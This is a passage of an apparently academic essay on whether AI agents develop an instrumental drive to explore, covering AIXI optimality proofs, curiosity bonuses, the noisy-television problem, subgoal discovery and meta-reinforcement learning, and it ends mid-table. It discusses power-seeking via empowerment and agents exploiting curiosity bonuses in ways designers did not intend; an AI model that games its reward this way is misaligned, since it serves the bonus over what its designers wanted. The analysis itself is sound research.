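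In 2010 Laurent Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI meets the weak standard. He showed that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior (one that starts with fixed probabilities and updates them on the evidence) meets it. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key to his proof was that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found this somewhat surprising, because researchers usually assume that Bayesian agents handle exploration in a principled way.

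Lattimore and Hutter went on to show that no deterministic agent can meet the strong standard, given any discount function that a computer can calculate. Their proof starts with a plain world with two levers, where "up" always gives half a point and "down" gives nothing. A strongly optimal agent can pull "down" now and then, but after some date it must avoid long unbroken runs of it. A second world matches the plain one until that date. From then on, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a full point for every further pull of "down". The agent never makes such a run, so it sees what it would have seen in the plain world. The value of its policy never rises above one half, when it could have had at least three quarters.

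An agent can meet the weak standard in deterministic worlds if it discounts the future by the same percentage at every step. Lattimore and Hutter's agent acts on the first hypothesis in its list that fits everything it has seen. At step $t$, with probability $1/t$, it starts a burst of random actions that lasts about $\log t$ steps. The bursts have to get longer because some rewards take many steps to reach. In its first million steps, the agent would start about 14 bursts and spend roughly a hundred steps exploring. It never stops exploring, but exploration takes up a smaller and smaller share of its time.

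This balance fails for an agent that becomes more far-sighted as it ages. If its horizon grows in proportion to its age, a useful burst has to last about as long as the agent has already lived. Lattimore and Hutter proved that for one discount function of this kind, no policy meets even the weak standard.

### Beliefs that rule out experiments

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that AIXI's exploration depends heavily on its initial beliefs. For any computable policy, they constructed a "dogmatic prior" that puts most of its weight on a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it.

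With this prior, a paperclip agent might be 99% sure that using anything other than the bending machine will end production permanently. Bending wire gives it no evidence against this belief, because the ordinary world and the punishing world look identical until it tries something else. So the belief stays at 99% however long the agent lives. On a scale where the highest possible reward is 1, the agent expects at most about 0.01 from any alternative, and it will keep bending wire as long as it expects more than that from bending. In Leike and Hutter's example, AIXI predicts a sequence of binary digits. With a suitable dogmatic prior, it would stick to a method that gets one digit in three right, although random guessing would get half right.

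They also proved that if AIXI maximises reward over only a limited number of steps, then for any policy, some prior makes that policy the only optimal one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with bounded computation, from taking any action. So maximising expected reward doesn't by itself imply any exploration. A claim that almost all rational agents will search needs assumptions about their beliefs as well as their goals.

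Leike and Hutter consider these priors unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They think the underlying problem is that an agent that discounts the future has to start exploiting before it has explored enough to overcome its initial bias. The stamping press example supports this, since the agent gave up after one failure even with a uniform prior, which is hardly dogmatic.

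Bayesian agents do converge on the best policy in ergodic Markov decision processes, provided their horizon grows without limit. In these environments, the agent can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake it makes while exploring is permanent. The growing horizon ensures that it always has enough time left to benefit from exploring. Outside this class of environments, the negative results still stand, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats them in its account of AIXI.

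None of this shows that AIXI is irrational. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter suggests regarding it as optimal by construction, in the same sense as Gittins's solution to the bandit problem. On that view, its failure to converge reflects how much harder it is to act without knowing the environment. This defence seems right, but it also means that an agent can be fully rational by Omohundro's standard and have no drive to keep searching.

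### Agents built to keep exploring

Designers can add the exploration that AIXI lacks. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent called Inq that goes further and meets the strong standard in every computable environment, including random ones, as long as its horizon doesn't keep growing.

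Lattimore and Hutter's proof does not apply to Inq because Inq chooses at random when to explore. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ will explore infinitely often, even though that probability falls towards zero. Someone designing an environment with a hidden prize therefore cannot pick a step after which the agent will never look for it.

Inq's chance of starting or continuing an experiment is proportional to how much it expects to learn, up to a limit. At any step, the limit is one in two for an experiment that takes a single step, and one in 1,100 for each ten-step experiment it could be following. It measures learning by information gain, which compares the weights of its hypotheses before and after new evidence $e$:

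$$IG = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid e)\,\log_2\frac{w(\nu \mid e)}{w(\nu)}$$

If Inq thinks two hypotheses equally likely and finds out which is true, it gains one bit. It gains nothing from watching a coin it already knows is fair, even though it can't predict the tosses.

Cohen and colleagues proved that Inq's chance of exploring falls to zero over time, because it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty about which environment it is in. If that uncertainty were 20 bits, Inq couldn't expect to gain more than 20 bits of information in its whole life, so the amount it could expect to gain at each step would have to shrink.

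Knowledge-seeking agents have no external reward. Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, described an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely, and proved that it is strongly optimal by that standard for a class of horizons. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes two versions. An entropy-seeking agent looks for observations it can't predict, while an information-seeking agent maximises information gain. The two behave differently in a random world, where the entropy-seeking agent would keep watching a fair coin for ever. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, showed that the information-seeking agent doesn't mistake noise for information and avoids traps it couldn't escape. It also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI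 can fail to do.

These agents show that persistent exploration is possible, but they are poor evidence for an instrumental drive. Inq follows a separate rule for exploring, which can make it learn things with no foreseeable use for its reward. For a knowledge-seeking agent, learning is the final goal. In both cases the designer built in the exploration, whereas Omohundro predicted that it would arise from goals that don't include it. Exploring forever can also be dangerous, since *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that even a weakly optimal agent must try every computable policy again and again.

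### Does Self-AIXI maximise empowerment?

According to a recent argument about Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, universal agents have always had something like a drive to explore. AIXI plans by searching through all its possible future actions. Self-AIXI instead learns to predict its own future actions, and picks the action that looks best given that prediction.

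Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) claim in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that as Self-AIXI improves, it maximises its empowerment. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of actions could carry about what happens next. An agent that can walk through any of four doors into four different rooms has two bits of empowerment, and an agent locked in a cell has none. An agent that maximised empowerment would seek positions with many options. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that power-seeking can come from curiosity as well as from the pursuit of reward.

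They start by adding a term to Self-AIXI that penalises differences between its predicted policy $\zeta$ and AIXI's policy $\pi^*$. With the weight of that term at zero, the agent is the original Self-AIXI. They then rewrite a standard approximation of empowerment, $\mathcal{E}$, as

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{\zeta}\left[-\text{difference}(\pi^*, \zeta)\right] + \mathcal{I}$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is empowerment itself. The difference is zero when the two policies match and positive otherwise. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that Self-AIXI's policy approaches AIXI's as it learns, so the difference shrinks and $\mathcal{E}$ rises to its maximum.

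The equation doesn't support the claim about behaviour. Because $\mathcal{E}$ already contains a maximum over $\zeta$, its value can't depend on how much of $\zeta$ the agent has learned. Even without the maximum, learning would only bring an estimate of empowerment closer to the real quantity $\mathcal{I}$. It wouldn't move the agent to a position where $\mathcal{I}$ is larger, since an agent locked in a cell could learn $\pi^*$ perfectly and still have no options.

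The convergence result that Hayashi and Takahashi take from Catt and colleagues is also weaker than they need. It shows that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches the best that AIXI could expect. Two policies can earn the same reward while choosing different actions, so this doesn't prove that the difference between the policies disappears. If Self-AIXI does come to act like AIXI, it should also stop exploring where AIXI stops. Hayashi and Takahashi say that AIXI eventually acts optimally as long as it gives the true environment some probability. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors are counterexamples, because they give every computable environment some probability and AIXI can still fail to act optimally with them.

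Hayashi and Takahashi's paper contains a proposed rewriting of one quantity and a convergence result from earlier work, and its link to power-seeking is an interpretation. They describe their results as primarily conceptual and report no experiments. Their closing example is more persuasive than the mathematics. If two regions offer the same short-term reward, an agent has reason to prefer the one with more possible actions, because it may find something valuable there. But an agent that only wants reward would have the same preference if it looked far enough ahead. The example therefore illustrates the value of information and doesn't require a separate drive for empowerment.

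### Worlds that change and rivals that learn

The Gittins rule assumes that an option stays the same while the agent isn't using it. If the press might improve in the meantime, an old failure becomes weaker evidence over time, and eventually another test is worthwhile. Lattimore and Hutter similarly observe that once an agent stops exploring, the environment can change without the agent noticing.

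Suppose that each day there is a one in 1,000 chance of a change that makes some other method better than the agent's current one by 10 clips a day. The agent can find out only by checking, which reduces its output by 200 clips. If it checks every $n$ days, it loses $200/n$ clips a day to checking. A change goes unnoticed for $n/2$ days on average, so the agent loses another $0.005n$ clips a day by using the worse method. The total loss is lowest when $n$ is 200. The agent should therefore keep checking about every 200 days as long as the world keeps changing at this pace and it has a long future ahead. If changes became a quarter as frequent, it should check half as often, and if they stopped, it should stop checking.

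Rivals that learn can keep an agent searching and make the search harder. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic computable policy meets even the weak standard in every computable environment. For any such policy, an environment can run the same program to predict the agent's next action, then reward only the alternative. The agent never earns anything, although the opposite action would earn the maximum every time. They thought such hostile environments unusual, but remarked in their discussion, without proving it, that if the environment is itself a learning agent, the result could be a "complexity arms race without bound". The rate of search might then stay constant or even rise, since each side's discoveries would make the other's methods out of date.

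Competition can also end a search. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random with equal probability can't lose on average, whatever the opponent learns, and two such players have nothing more to learn about each other. Other agents may also make experiments less informative. In *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, customers can turn down an offer to influence what the seller concludes about them, so the seller often does best to set prices that reveal nothing useful. Whether adaptive rivals keep an agent searching therefore depends on the game. Where they do, the pressure to search comes from competition and not from the agent's goal alone.

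### An endless supply of options

The agent with one press had nothing else to try once it gave up. The outcome changes when the supply of options is endless, as in the bandits with infinitely many arms that Donald Berry and colleagues studied in 1997. If the agent has unlimited untried presses, each with its own unknown success rate, there will always be one with an index of 0.70, so the agent will never go back to a bending machine that succeeds 55% of the time. But it will still stop searching once it has a press whose record keeps its index above 0.70, even though better presses certainly exist.

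With no discounting and a fixed number of attempts $n$, a simple rule shows how much search is worthwhile. The agent uses each new press until it fails, and discards it. When a press succeeds $m$ times in a row, the agent keeps it for good. If all success rates are equally likely, one press in $m+1$ passes this test, so the agent discards $m$ presses on average, at a cost of one failure each. A press that passes will go on to fail about once in every $m$ attempts. The total number of failures is about

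$$m + \frac{n}{m}$$

which is smallest when $m = \sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 attempts ahead, the agent should demand 100 successes in a row and can expect to discard about 100 presses. With a million attempts, both numbers rise to about 1,000. The search takes up 5% of its attempts in the shorter case and less than 1% in the longer one. As with Weitzman's boxes, a longer future justifies more searching but a smaller share of the agent's time, and the search comes early and then ends.

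### Ideas that combine

An endless supply of presses doesn't sustain the search, because no press can do better than 100% and the room for improvement runs out. There may be no such ceiling when new techniques can also be combined to make further ones. In 1998 Weitzman built a theory of economic growth on this idea, which he called recombinant growth. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs, and 100 make 4,950. If one pair in 50 yields a new technique, an agent with more than 50 techniques creates untested pairs faster than it tests them. In Weitzman's theory, the eventual limit is therefore the work of turning combinations into something usable.

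How long an agent should keep searching therefore depends on what a discovery is worth. Suppose testing a pair takes the paperclip agent a full day, during which it makes nothing, and one test in 50 succeeds. If each success raises its daily output by 1%, a test raises expected daily output by 0.02%. That gain outweighs the lost day of production whenever more than 5,000 days remain, no matter how productive the agent already is. With 10,000 days ahead, the agent should search for the first 5,000, and with 100,000 days, for the first 95,000. A longer future increases the share of time it should spend searching, whereas in the example of the presses it reduced that share.

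If each discovery instead adds a fixed 10 clips a day to an initial output of 100, the agent should spend a little under half its time searching in both cases. As its output rises, it gives up more clips for each day of searching, while each discovery still adds the same 10 clips a day.

If searching brings percentage gains and there is no deadline, an agent that doesn't discount the future would always do better to postpone production for one more day, and so would never make a clip. An agent that discounts the future by more than about 0.02% a day shouldn't start searching at all. An agent that could search and produce at the same time would avoid these extremes and might search at a steady rate indefinitely.

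Of these cases, this one comes closest to an open-ended search, but it depends on gains that compound forever and never become harder to find. Under the 100,000-day plan, the agent would make about 1,900 discoveries and multiply its daily output by roughly 160 million, but it would probably run short of steel long before reaching that level. Once something caps its output, the remaining improvements get smaller, and the share of its time worth spending on search falls again.

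## Is exploration in reinforcement learning the same thing?

Much of the exploration in reinforcement learning looks like Omohundro's creativity drive but has a different cause. An agent may try something new because its training algorithm makes it act at random, because its designer rewards it for novelty, or because it expects the attempt to lead to more task reward later. Only the third reason makes the exploration an example of the drive.

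The simplest way to explore is to act at random. Under epsilon-greedy, the agent takes a random action with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. Algorithms for continuous control, such as moving a robot's arm, often make random changes to the best controller found so far, as Oudeyer explains in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). Another method, the entropy bonus, adds a term to the training objective that grows as the agent's choices become less predictable, whether or not the agent learns anything from them. In all these cases the algorithm imposes the exploration, and the agent doesn't weigh what it might learn against what it gives up.

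A designer can instead add an intrinsic reward, which is a reward for novelty, surprise or learning that is separate from the reward for the task. An agent with such a reward may plan carefully to reach an unfamiliar place, but it then pursues novelty for its own sake, alongside the task.

### How to tell them apart

The paperclip agent tried the stamping press even though it expected the press to succeed 50% of the time and its bending machine 55% of the time. It explored without random actions or an exploration bonus.

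Now suppose the agent knows that the press will leave the factory after one use. Anything it learned about the press would be useless, so it should bend wire, because 55% is better than 50%. An epsilon-greedy agent that acts at random on 10% of its steps would still choose the press on about 5% of all steps. An agent that gets a bonus of a tenth of a clip for using an unfamiliar machine would also try the press, because 0.5 plus 0.1 is more than 0.55.

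| Why the agent tries the press | If the designer removes random actions and bonuses | If the information becomes useless |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm picks actions at random | It stops | It continues |
| The designer rewards novelty | It stops | It continues |
| The agent expects more clips later | It continues | It stops |

Both changes are necessary, because the cause of exploration can be hard to see. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes a simulated animal that learns to find food. The best-performing reward that depended only on eating was slightly negative whenever the animal was hungry. The animal started with an estimate of about zero for every action, so each failure made that action look worse than the ones it hadn't tried. This made it explore efficiently without a bonus for novelty. But it would also have tried actions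 whose results could never matter, so making the information useless would distinguish this kind of exploration from a search for useful information.

The test has practical limits. A trained agent may keep exploring from habit after the bonus is gone, so the designer has to train it further without the bonus or train a new one without it. The agent must also be able to find out that the information is useless. If it stops exploring only after thousands of further trials, training has removed a habit, and the agent may never have judged how useful the information was.

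### Rewards for curiosity

Designers usually add an intrinsic reward to the task reward:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + \beta\, b$$

Here $b$ is the bonus and $\beta$ is a weight that the designer chooses. The agent optimizes only for its task if $\beta$ is zero, and almost only for the bonus if $\beta$ is very large.

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has been in a state $s$. If $N(s)$ is the number of visits, a common form is

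$$b = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

The first visit earns a bonus of 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1, so the agent has less and less reason to return. Counting works in a small grid, but a paperclip agent that sees its factory through a camera will hardly ever get exactly the same image twice, so nearly every count would be one and everything would seem new.

Prediction error avoids this problem. The agent learns a model that predicts what it will observe next, and its bonus is the size of the model's mistake:

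$$b = \lVert \hat{o}_{t+1} - o_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ is the prediction and $o_{t+1}$ is what the agent observes. Familiar events become predictable and stop earning a bonus, even if no two images are identical. Agents trained on a bonus of this kind alone learned to play many Atari video games without seeing the score, as *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) reports. When two such agents played Pong against each other, they learned to keep up rallies. That is a skill, but a player scores in Pong by ending the rally.

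The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement instead of error. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008), the agent stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it. Its bonus is the number of bits it saves when its method of compression improves. If $C_{\text{old}}(h)$ and $C_{\text{new}}(h)$ are the lengths of the compressed history $h$ before and after the improvement, then

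$$b = C_{\text{old}}(h) - C_{\text{new}}(h)$$

Suppose the paperclip agent's records take a million bits, and the agent notices that the bending machine jams on every fortieth clip. If this lets it compress the records to 900,000 bits, it gets a reward of 100,000 once, and nothing for observing the same pattern again. Schmidhuber's own example is Newton's law of gravity, a short formula that greatly shortens the description of many falling objects.

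### The noisy television

A bonus for prediction error fails when some events can't be predicted. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can never predict every pixel, so it keeps getting a bonus for watching the leaves, although they don't affect it. Researchers usually call this the noisy-television problem, after a screen that shows random images. Even with a perfect model of the world, the agent would still get the largest bonus where events were most random.

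*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists four causes of prediction error. The model may have seen too few similar examples, the event may be random, the model may lack necessary information or be too simple, or training may have failed to find the best version of the model. Only a shortage of examples is a good reason to explore, but the error doesn't show which cause produced it.

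*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) measured the effect in a grid of 30 by 30 cells. In half of the cells, the agent saw a new random string of 200 binary digits on every visit. The other 450 cells were predictable. An agent given a bonus for prediction error started on the random side of the boundary and moved around the grid for 35,000 steps. Over five runs, its model ended with an average error of 7.11 on the predictable cells. The lowest error any model could achieve on the random cells is about 7.07, so the agent predicted the predictable cells about as badly as a perfect model would predict the random ones. The experiment is small, its designers were promoting a different bonus, and starting on the random side made the agent more likely to get stuck there. But it shows that an agent rewarded for prediction error can learn almost nothing about its environment.

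Designers have tried several remedies. One is to make the agent predict only those features of the world that its own actions can affect, so that it ignores leaves in a breeze. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that this fails if the agent has a remote control, because its own actions then change the channel. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* added a television to a maze, along with an action that changed the channel, and found that the randomness could be a problem for its agents. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) proposes a model that learns, after each event, to separate what was random from what was merely new.

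Schmidhuber's bonus deals with noise more directly, because it rewards an agent for getting better at compressing what it sees. An agent in a dark room can already compress its observations, and an agent in front of white noise can never learn to, so neither earns the bonus and both should move on.

But an agent can learn something real that doesn't help with its goal. The paperclip agent could earn a bonus for compression by working out the timetable of the trains that pass its factory, and this wouldn't help it make clips. Schmidhuber assumes that in realistic worlds a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks, and he says he is ignoring the possibility that curiosity does harm. He also doesn't account for the clips the agent could have made in the time it spent watching trains.

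*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains the failures by treating a curiosity bonus as a rough estimate of the value of information. Watching the television provides no information useful for the task, but the prediction error stays high, so the agent can keep collecting the bonus in a way its designer didn't intend. An agent that calculated the value of information correctly would not need the bonus and would ignore the television unless what it showed could change a decision.

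### Curiosity that ends with an answer

Someone who sees part of a word on a mug will usually turn the mug to read the rest and then stop, unlike an agent stuck in front of a television. In *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning*, Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022) point out that intrinsic rewards tend instead to encourage an agent to return to the situation it was rewarded for being in, or to similar ones.

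Specific curiosity is a desire for the answer to a particular question. Ady and colleagues identify three properties they want to reproduce in machines. The agent goes directly to where it expects to find the answer, it loses interest once it has the answer, and over time it comes to prefer places that raise new questions.

They demonstrated these properties in an 11-by-11 grid. Whenever the agent reached the central cell, a module gave it a target chosen at random from nine cells near the top. A temporary set of values led it straight to the target and then disappeared, while a permanent set recorded its lasting preferences. Over 30 trials of 5,000 steps each, the central cell gained the most value in the permanent set and the targets gained little, so the agent learned to return to the center for new targets rather than revisit old ones.

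This resembles seeking information for a task, where an agent also has no use for an answer it already has. But the grid never gave any task reward, so none of the answers were useful, and the agent kept returning to the centre anyway. By the test above, its curiosity was not instrumental. Ady and colleagues also wrote the rules for which cell raised a question and which cells could answer it. They say they did not address how an agent could recognise a gap in its own knowledge or predict what would fill it, which an agent searching for new subgoals would need to do.

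### Who decides what makes a good subgoal?

Omohundro's agent adopts new subgoals as well as learning about its surroundings. Reinforcement learning has a standard way to represent subgoals, the options framework, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh set out in 1999. An option consists of the states in which the agent can start it, a policy to follow, and a condition for stopping. For example, a "fetch wire" option could start anywhere in the factory, guide the agent to the store, and stop when the agent has wire. The agent can choose an option the same way it chooses a single action.

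A programmer who writes "fetch wire" has chosen the subgoal, and the agent decides only when to pursue it. Later methods find subgoals automatically. In 2001 Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto described a program that looked for places the agent passed through on successful attempts but not on failed ones, such as a doorway between two rooms. The program then created an option for reaching each place it found. It found the doorway itself, but the researchers had decided that such places make good subgoals.

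Another approach adjusts the options to increase task reward. Pierre-Luc Bacon and colleagues did this in 2017 with a method called option-critic, which trains each option's policy and stopping condition together with the agent's choice among options. The criterion is the task itself, as it is for Omohundro, but the training algorithm makes the adjustments, so the agent need not search itself. In practice, such options often shrink to a single step or grow until one covers the whole task, so designers add terms to the training objective to keep them useful.

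Designers can also reward agents for acquiring skills before they have a task. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in a paper also called *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, presented early results from agents intended to build hierarchies of reusable skills this way. Designers hope these skills will help with many later problems.

Oudeyer describes a robot that sets its own goals. It sits in front of two joysticks. One of them can move a toy crane, which can push a ball that the robot can't reach. An engineer wants the robot to move the ball. If the engineer rewards only movements of the ball, the robot will almost never get a reward, because most random movements of its arm don't even touch a joystick.

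Instead, the robot invents goals such as moving its hand to the left or pushing a joystick along a certain path. For each goal, it defines an internal reward that measures how close it came. It then spends its time on the goals where it is improving fastest. At first this means moving its hand, which sometimes knocks a joystick. It can learn from these accidents about goals it wasn't pursuing. Joysticks then offer the fastest progress, which leads it to the crane and, within a few hours, to the ball.

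The robot chose to practise with the joystick by following a rule its designers had chosen, and that rule did not depend on whether a goal would help to move the ball. So when the robot took up pushing the joystick as a goal, it was not a subgoal of moving the ball in the sense used here, although it turned out to be a necessary step. Cédric Colas, Oudeyer and colleagues call agents that generate and pursue their own goals autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal".

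Lopes and Montesano (2014), in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, make a similar distinction between "exploration", in which an agent gathers information about its environment, and "curiosity", in which it discovers and creates its own goals when nobody has defined a task. Omohundro's agent creates new subgoals, as the curious agent does, but it judges all of them by a final goal it already has, so it fits neither description exactly.

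Self-generated goals may still help with a problem that expected utility handles badly. Oudeyer imagines a baby of eight or nine months who wants a box of sweets on top of a tall piece of furniture. The baby can't assign a probability to pushing a chair to the furniture and climbing it, because he has no concept of using a chair that way. The paperclip agent faced the same problem of unawareness with stamping. If the baby tries only to get closer to the sweets, he will crawl to the foot of the furniture and reach up without success. He would do better to forget the sweets for a few months and play. Playing can teach him to walk, climb and use tools, which would make the sweets much easier to reach. A reward for learning can lead an agent to actions it has never thought of. An agent that searches only for the sake of its task would first have to estimate that aimless play was likely to help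 with the task.

### Does curiosity need to be built in?

Silver, Singh and colleagues argue in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising a single reward may be enough to produce most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence. Their argument depends on the complexity of the world. An agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects may need to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help it, quarry stone, invent machines and even build a corporation. None of these activities needs its own reward. They conclude that success at one goal may require a "vast variety of subgoals".

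This is close to Omohundro's claim, though the example uses pebbles instead of paperclips. But most of the argument is about what a successful agent would have to do, not how it would become successful. Silver and colleagues define a good agent as one that performs well at maximising reward, perhaps using algorithms nobody has discovered yet. Such an agent has, almost by definition, whatever abilities the environment requires. They separately conjecture that powerful learning agents in complex environments will develop these abilities in practice. They don't guarantee how much experience this would take, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments.

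In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat objects that the paper repeats its thesis instead of supporting it with specific evidence. This is a little unfair, because Silver and colleagues do cite systems such as AlphaZero, which discovered new openings in Go when its only reward was for the game's outcome. They also admit that such examples are far narrower than the natural world. AlphaZero is also weak evidence about exploration, because its designers added random noise to its move choices during training.

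Singh and colleagues had reached an apparently opposite conclusion in 2010. They distinguished the designer's measure of success, which they called fitness, from the reward that the agent learns from. For a given agent, the best reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness over the environments it might face:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; E\left[F(h)\right]$$

Here $h$ is everything that happens in the agent's lifetime when it learns from reward $r$, and $F(h)$ is the resulting fitness. Fitness itself is one of the candidate reward functions, so the best candidate does at least as well as fitness would, and may do better.

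In one experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms in a grid of nine cells with three dead-end corridors. There was always one worm, at the end of a corridor, and the bird could see it only from there. When the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

Singh and colleagues added a bonus of $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. This bonus recovers over time, unlike one that depends on a count of visits, so the bird always has a reason to go back. That suits a world where an empty corridor may soon contain a worm. In the best reward function they found, the bonus had a weight of 0.989 and eating had a weight of 0.147.

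| The bird's reward | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating and the bonus | 408.7 |
| None, so it acted at random | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1.1 |

The bird that received a reward only for eating ate about one worm in its life. Removing the bonus ended the exploration, so the exploration was not instrumental. When planning, the bird assumed that its current view contained all the relevant information, so it had no record of which corridors it had just checked, and it came to expect food where it had eaten before. It also treated its current model of the world as certain. An agent that thinks it has nothing to learn assigns no value to information, so this bird couldn't have explored for the sake of later worms.

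The experiment therefore shows that a bonus can make up for abilities an agent lacks, not that an agent with those abilities would need one. If the bird had known the layout and remembered where it had looked, it could have gone from the end of one corridor to the end of the next in five steps and found a worm there about half the time. It would have needed fewer than nine steps per worm on average, so it could have found about 1,150 worms without a bonus. Singh and colleagues say that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations.

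In a second experiment, the agent was limited by a short life. It lived for 20,000 steps in a grid with two boxes, which contained no food until halfway through. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalised hunger less when a box was half open, so the agent spent its early life opening boxes. A reward for eating alone could not have encouraged this practice, because there was no food yet. When the food arrived, the agent already knew where the boxes were and how to reach them.

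The two papers are closer than their conclusions suggest, and Satinder Singh is an author of both. Silver and colleagues cite the 2010 paper and accept that an agent's internal reward may differ from its designer's goal if it serves that goal. They also accept that some knowledge has to be innate, as when a newborn gazelle has to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn. According to the 2010 paper, rewarding fitness alone would be enough if the agent had sufficient time, a stable environment, and a learning method and representation of the world that were sure to find the best policy. The remaining dispute is over how soon real agents will be good enough to do without the bonus.

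Schmidhuber takes a position between these two. He expects a universal learner, one that can in theory solve any problem, to discover curiosity by itself to the extent that curiosity helps. He still recommends building curiosity in, because discovering it from scratch could take an enormous amount of computation, especially when rewards are rare. The condition that curiosity helps is important because AIXI, the idealised agent discussed earlier, can stop exploring even when better options remain.

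### Boredom as a reward

Much of human curiosity appears to be built in, so it may not be good evidence for an instrumental drive, even though it often leads to something useful. Singh and colleagues review experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Learned rewards lose their appeal when food stops following them, but exploration doesn't, which is evidence against some psychologists' theory that animals learn to value exploration because it leads to food. Children also begin exploring very soon after birth, before they could have learned that it is useful.

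Boredom may work the same way. On one view, people find boredom unpleasant in itself, so it is part of the brain's reward function, although evolution selected it because bored people go and find useful things to do. Similarly, fear of heights helps people avoid fatal falls, but someone who grew up where heights were harmless would probably still have it. Evolution selected the reward for curiosity as a means to an end, roughly as a designer chooses a bonus, but people value curiosity partly as an end in itself.

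This account also has to include learning, because people discover that looking for something better helps when they are stuck, and mountaineers learn which heights are dangerous by understanding how people fall. One proposal for building a capable AI with a humanlike mind is therefore to give it boredom during its "childhood" and gradually reduce that boredom to zero as the AI learns more flexible strategies that serve the same purpose. If that worked, the agent would explore at first because its designer had rewarded exploration, and later because it expected the results to be useful.

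## Do agents trained only for task reward search on their own?

Agents can learn to explore from task reward alone, but mostly when their training rewards them across several attempts at the same problem. Training that rewards each attempt separately can make them explore less. This bears on whether the agents people build will search without anyone telling them to, which expected utility theory couldn't settle.

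### Repeated attempts at the same problem

In meta-reinforcement learning, designers train an agent on many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. The agent attempts each task several times, remembers its earlier attempts, and gets a reward that depends on all the attempts. A poor first attempt can therefore lead to more reward overall if it reveals something useful for the next.

Suppose a designer sends the paperclip agent to thousands of factories for three shifts each. Every factory has two unfamiliar machines, one that makes 150 clips a shift and one that makes 50. An agent that picks a machine and stays with it averages 300 clips per factory. An agent that switches after a bad first shift averages 400. Training will therefore strengthen the habit of switching, although nobody rewards switching itself. The agent can then use this habit in a new factory without further training.

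In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), Bauer, Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind used this method on a large scale to train an agent called AdA. They trained it in a simulated 3D world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks, where objects react to each other by rules. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, a purple cube might replace the sphere. The agent got a reward only when it satisfied its goal, and the designers hid some of the rules, so it often had to try combinations to find out what worked. It had between one and six trials at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each. The world reset between trials, but the agent kept its memory.

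AdA was tested on 1,000 tasks that were not in its training. In over 80% of cases, it scored higher on its last trial when it had more trials. In one task, it tried different pairs of objects until it found the right pair or reached a dead end, and in later trials it collected the right objects more directly. On 30 hand-made tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, though the players reported that the game lagged.

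The length of AdA's search depended on its training. Agents that had trained with at most six trials stopped improving after about 13. When Bauer and colleagues raised the maximum to 24 and lengthened the agents' memory to match, the agents kept improving for longer. The designers also chose training tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, which worked much better than choosing tasks at random. So AdA learned to explore in order to achieve its goals, but its designers had filled its world with problems where exploring helps.

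### Removing the conditions for exploration

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed that this kind of learning requires the same problem to recur, the agent to remember earlier attempts, and training to credit actions for rewards that arrive much later. They tested this by removing each condition in turn.

Rentschler and Roberts trained their agent, a small language model called Llama 3.2, to predict the value of each action from a record of past actions and rewards. In the simplest test, the agent played a slot machine with three arms. The arms had a fixed chance of changing after each pull, and they varied the average number of pulls between changes. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than random play, and 1 means it did as well as a player who always knows the best arm.

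| Average pulls before the arms changed | Trained agent | Thompson sampling | Epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
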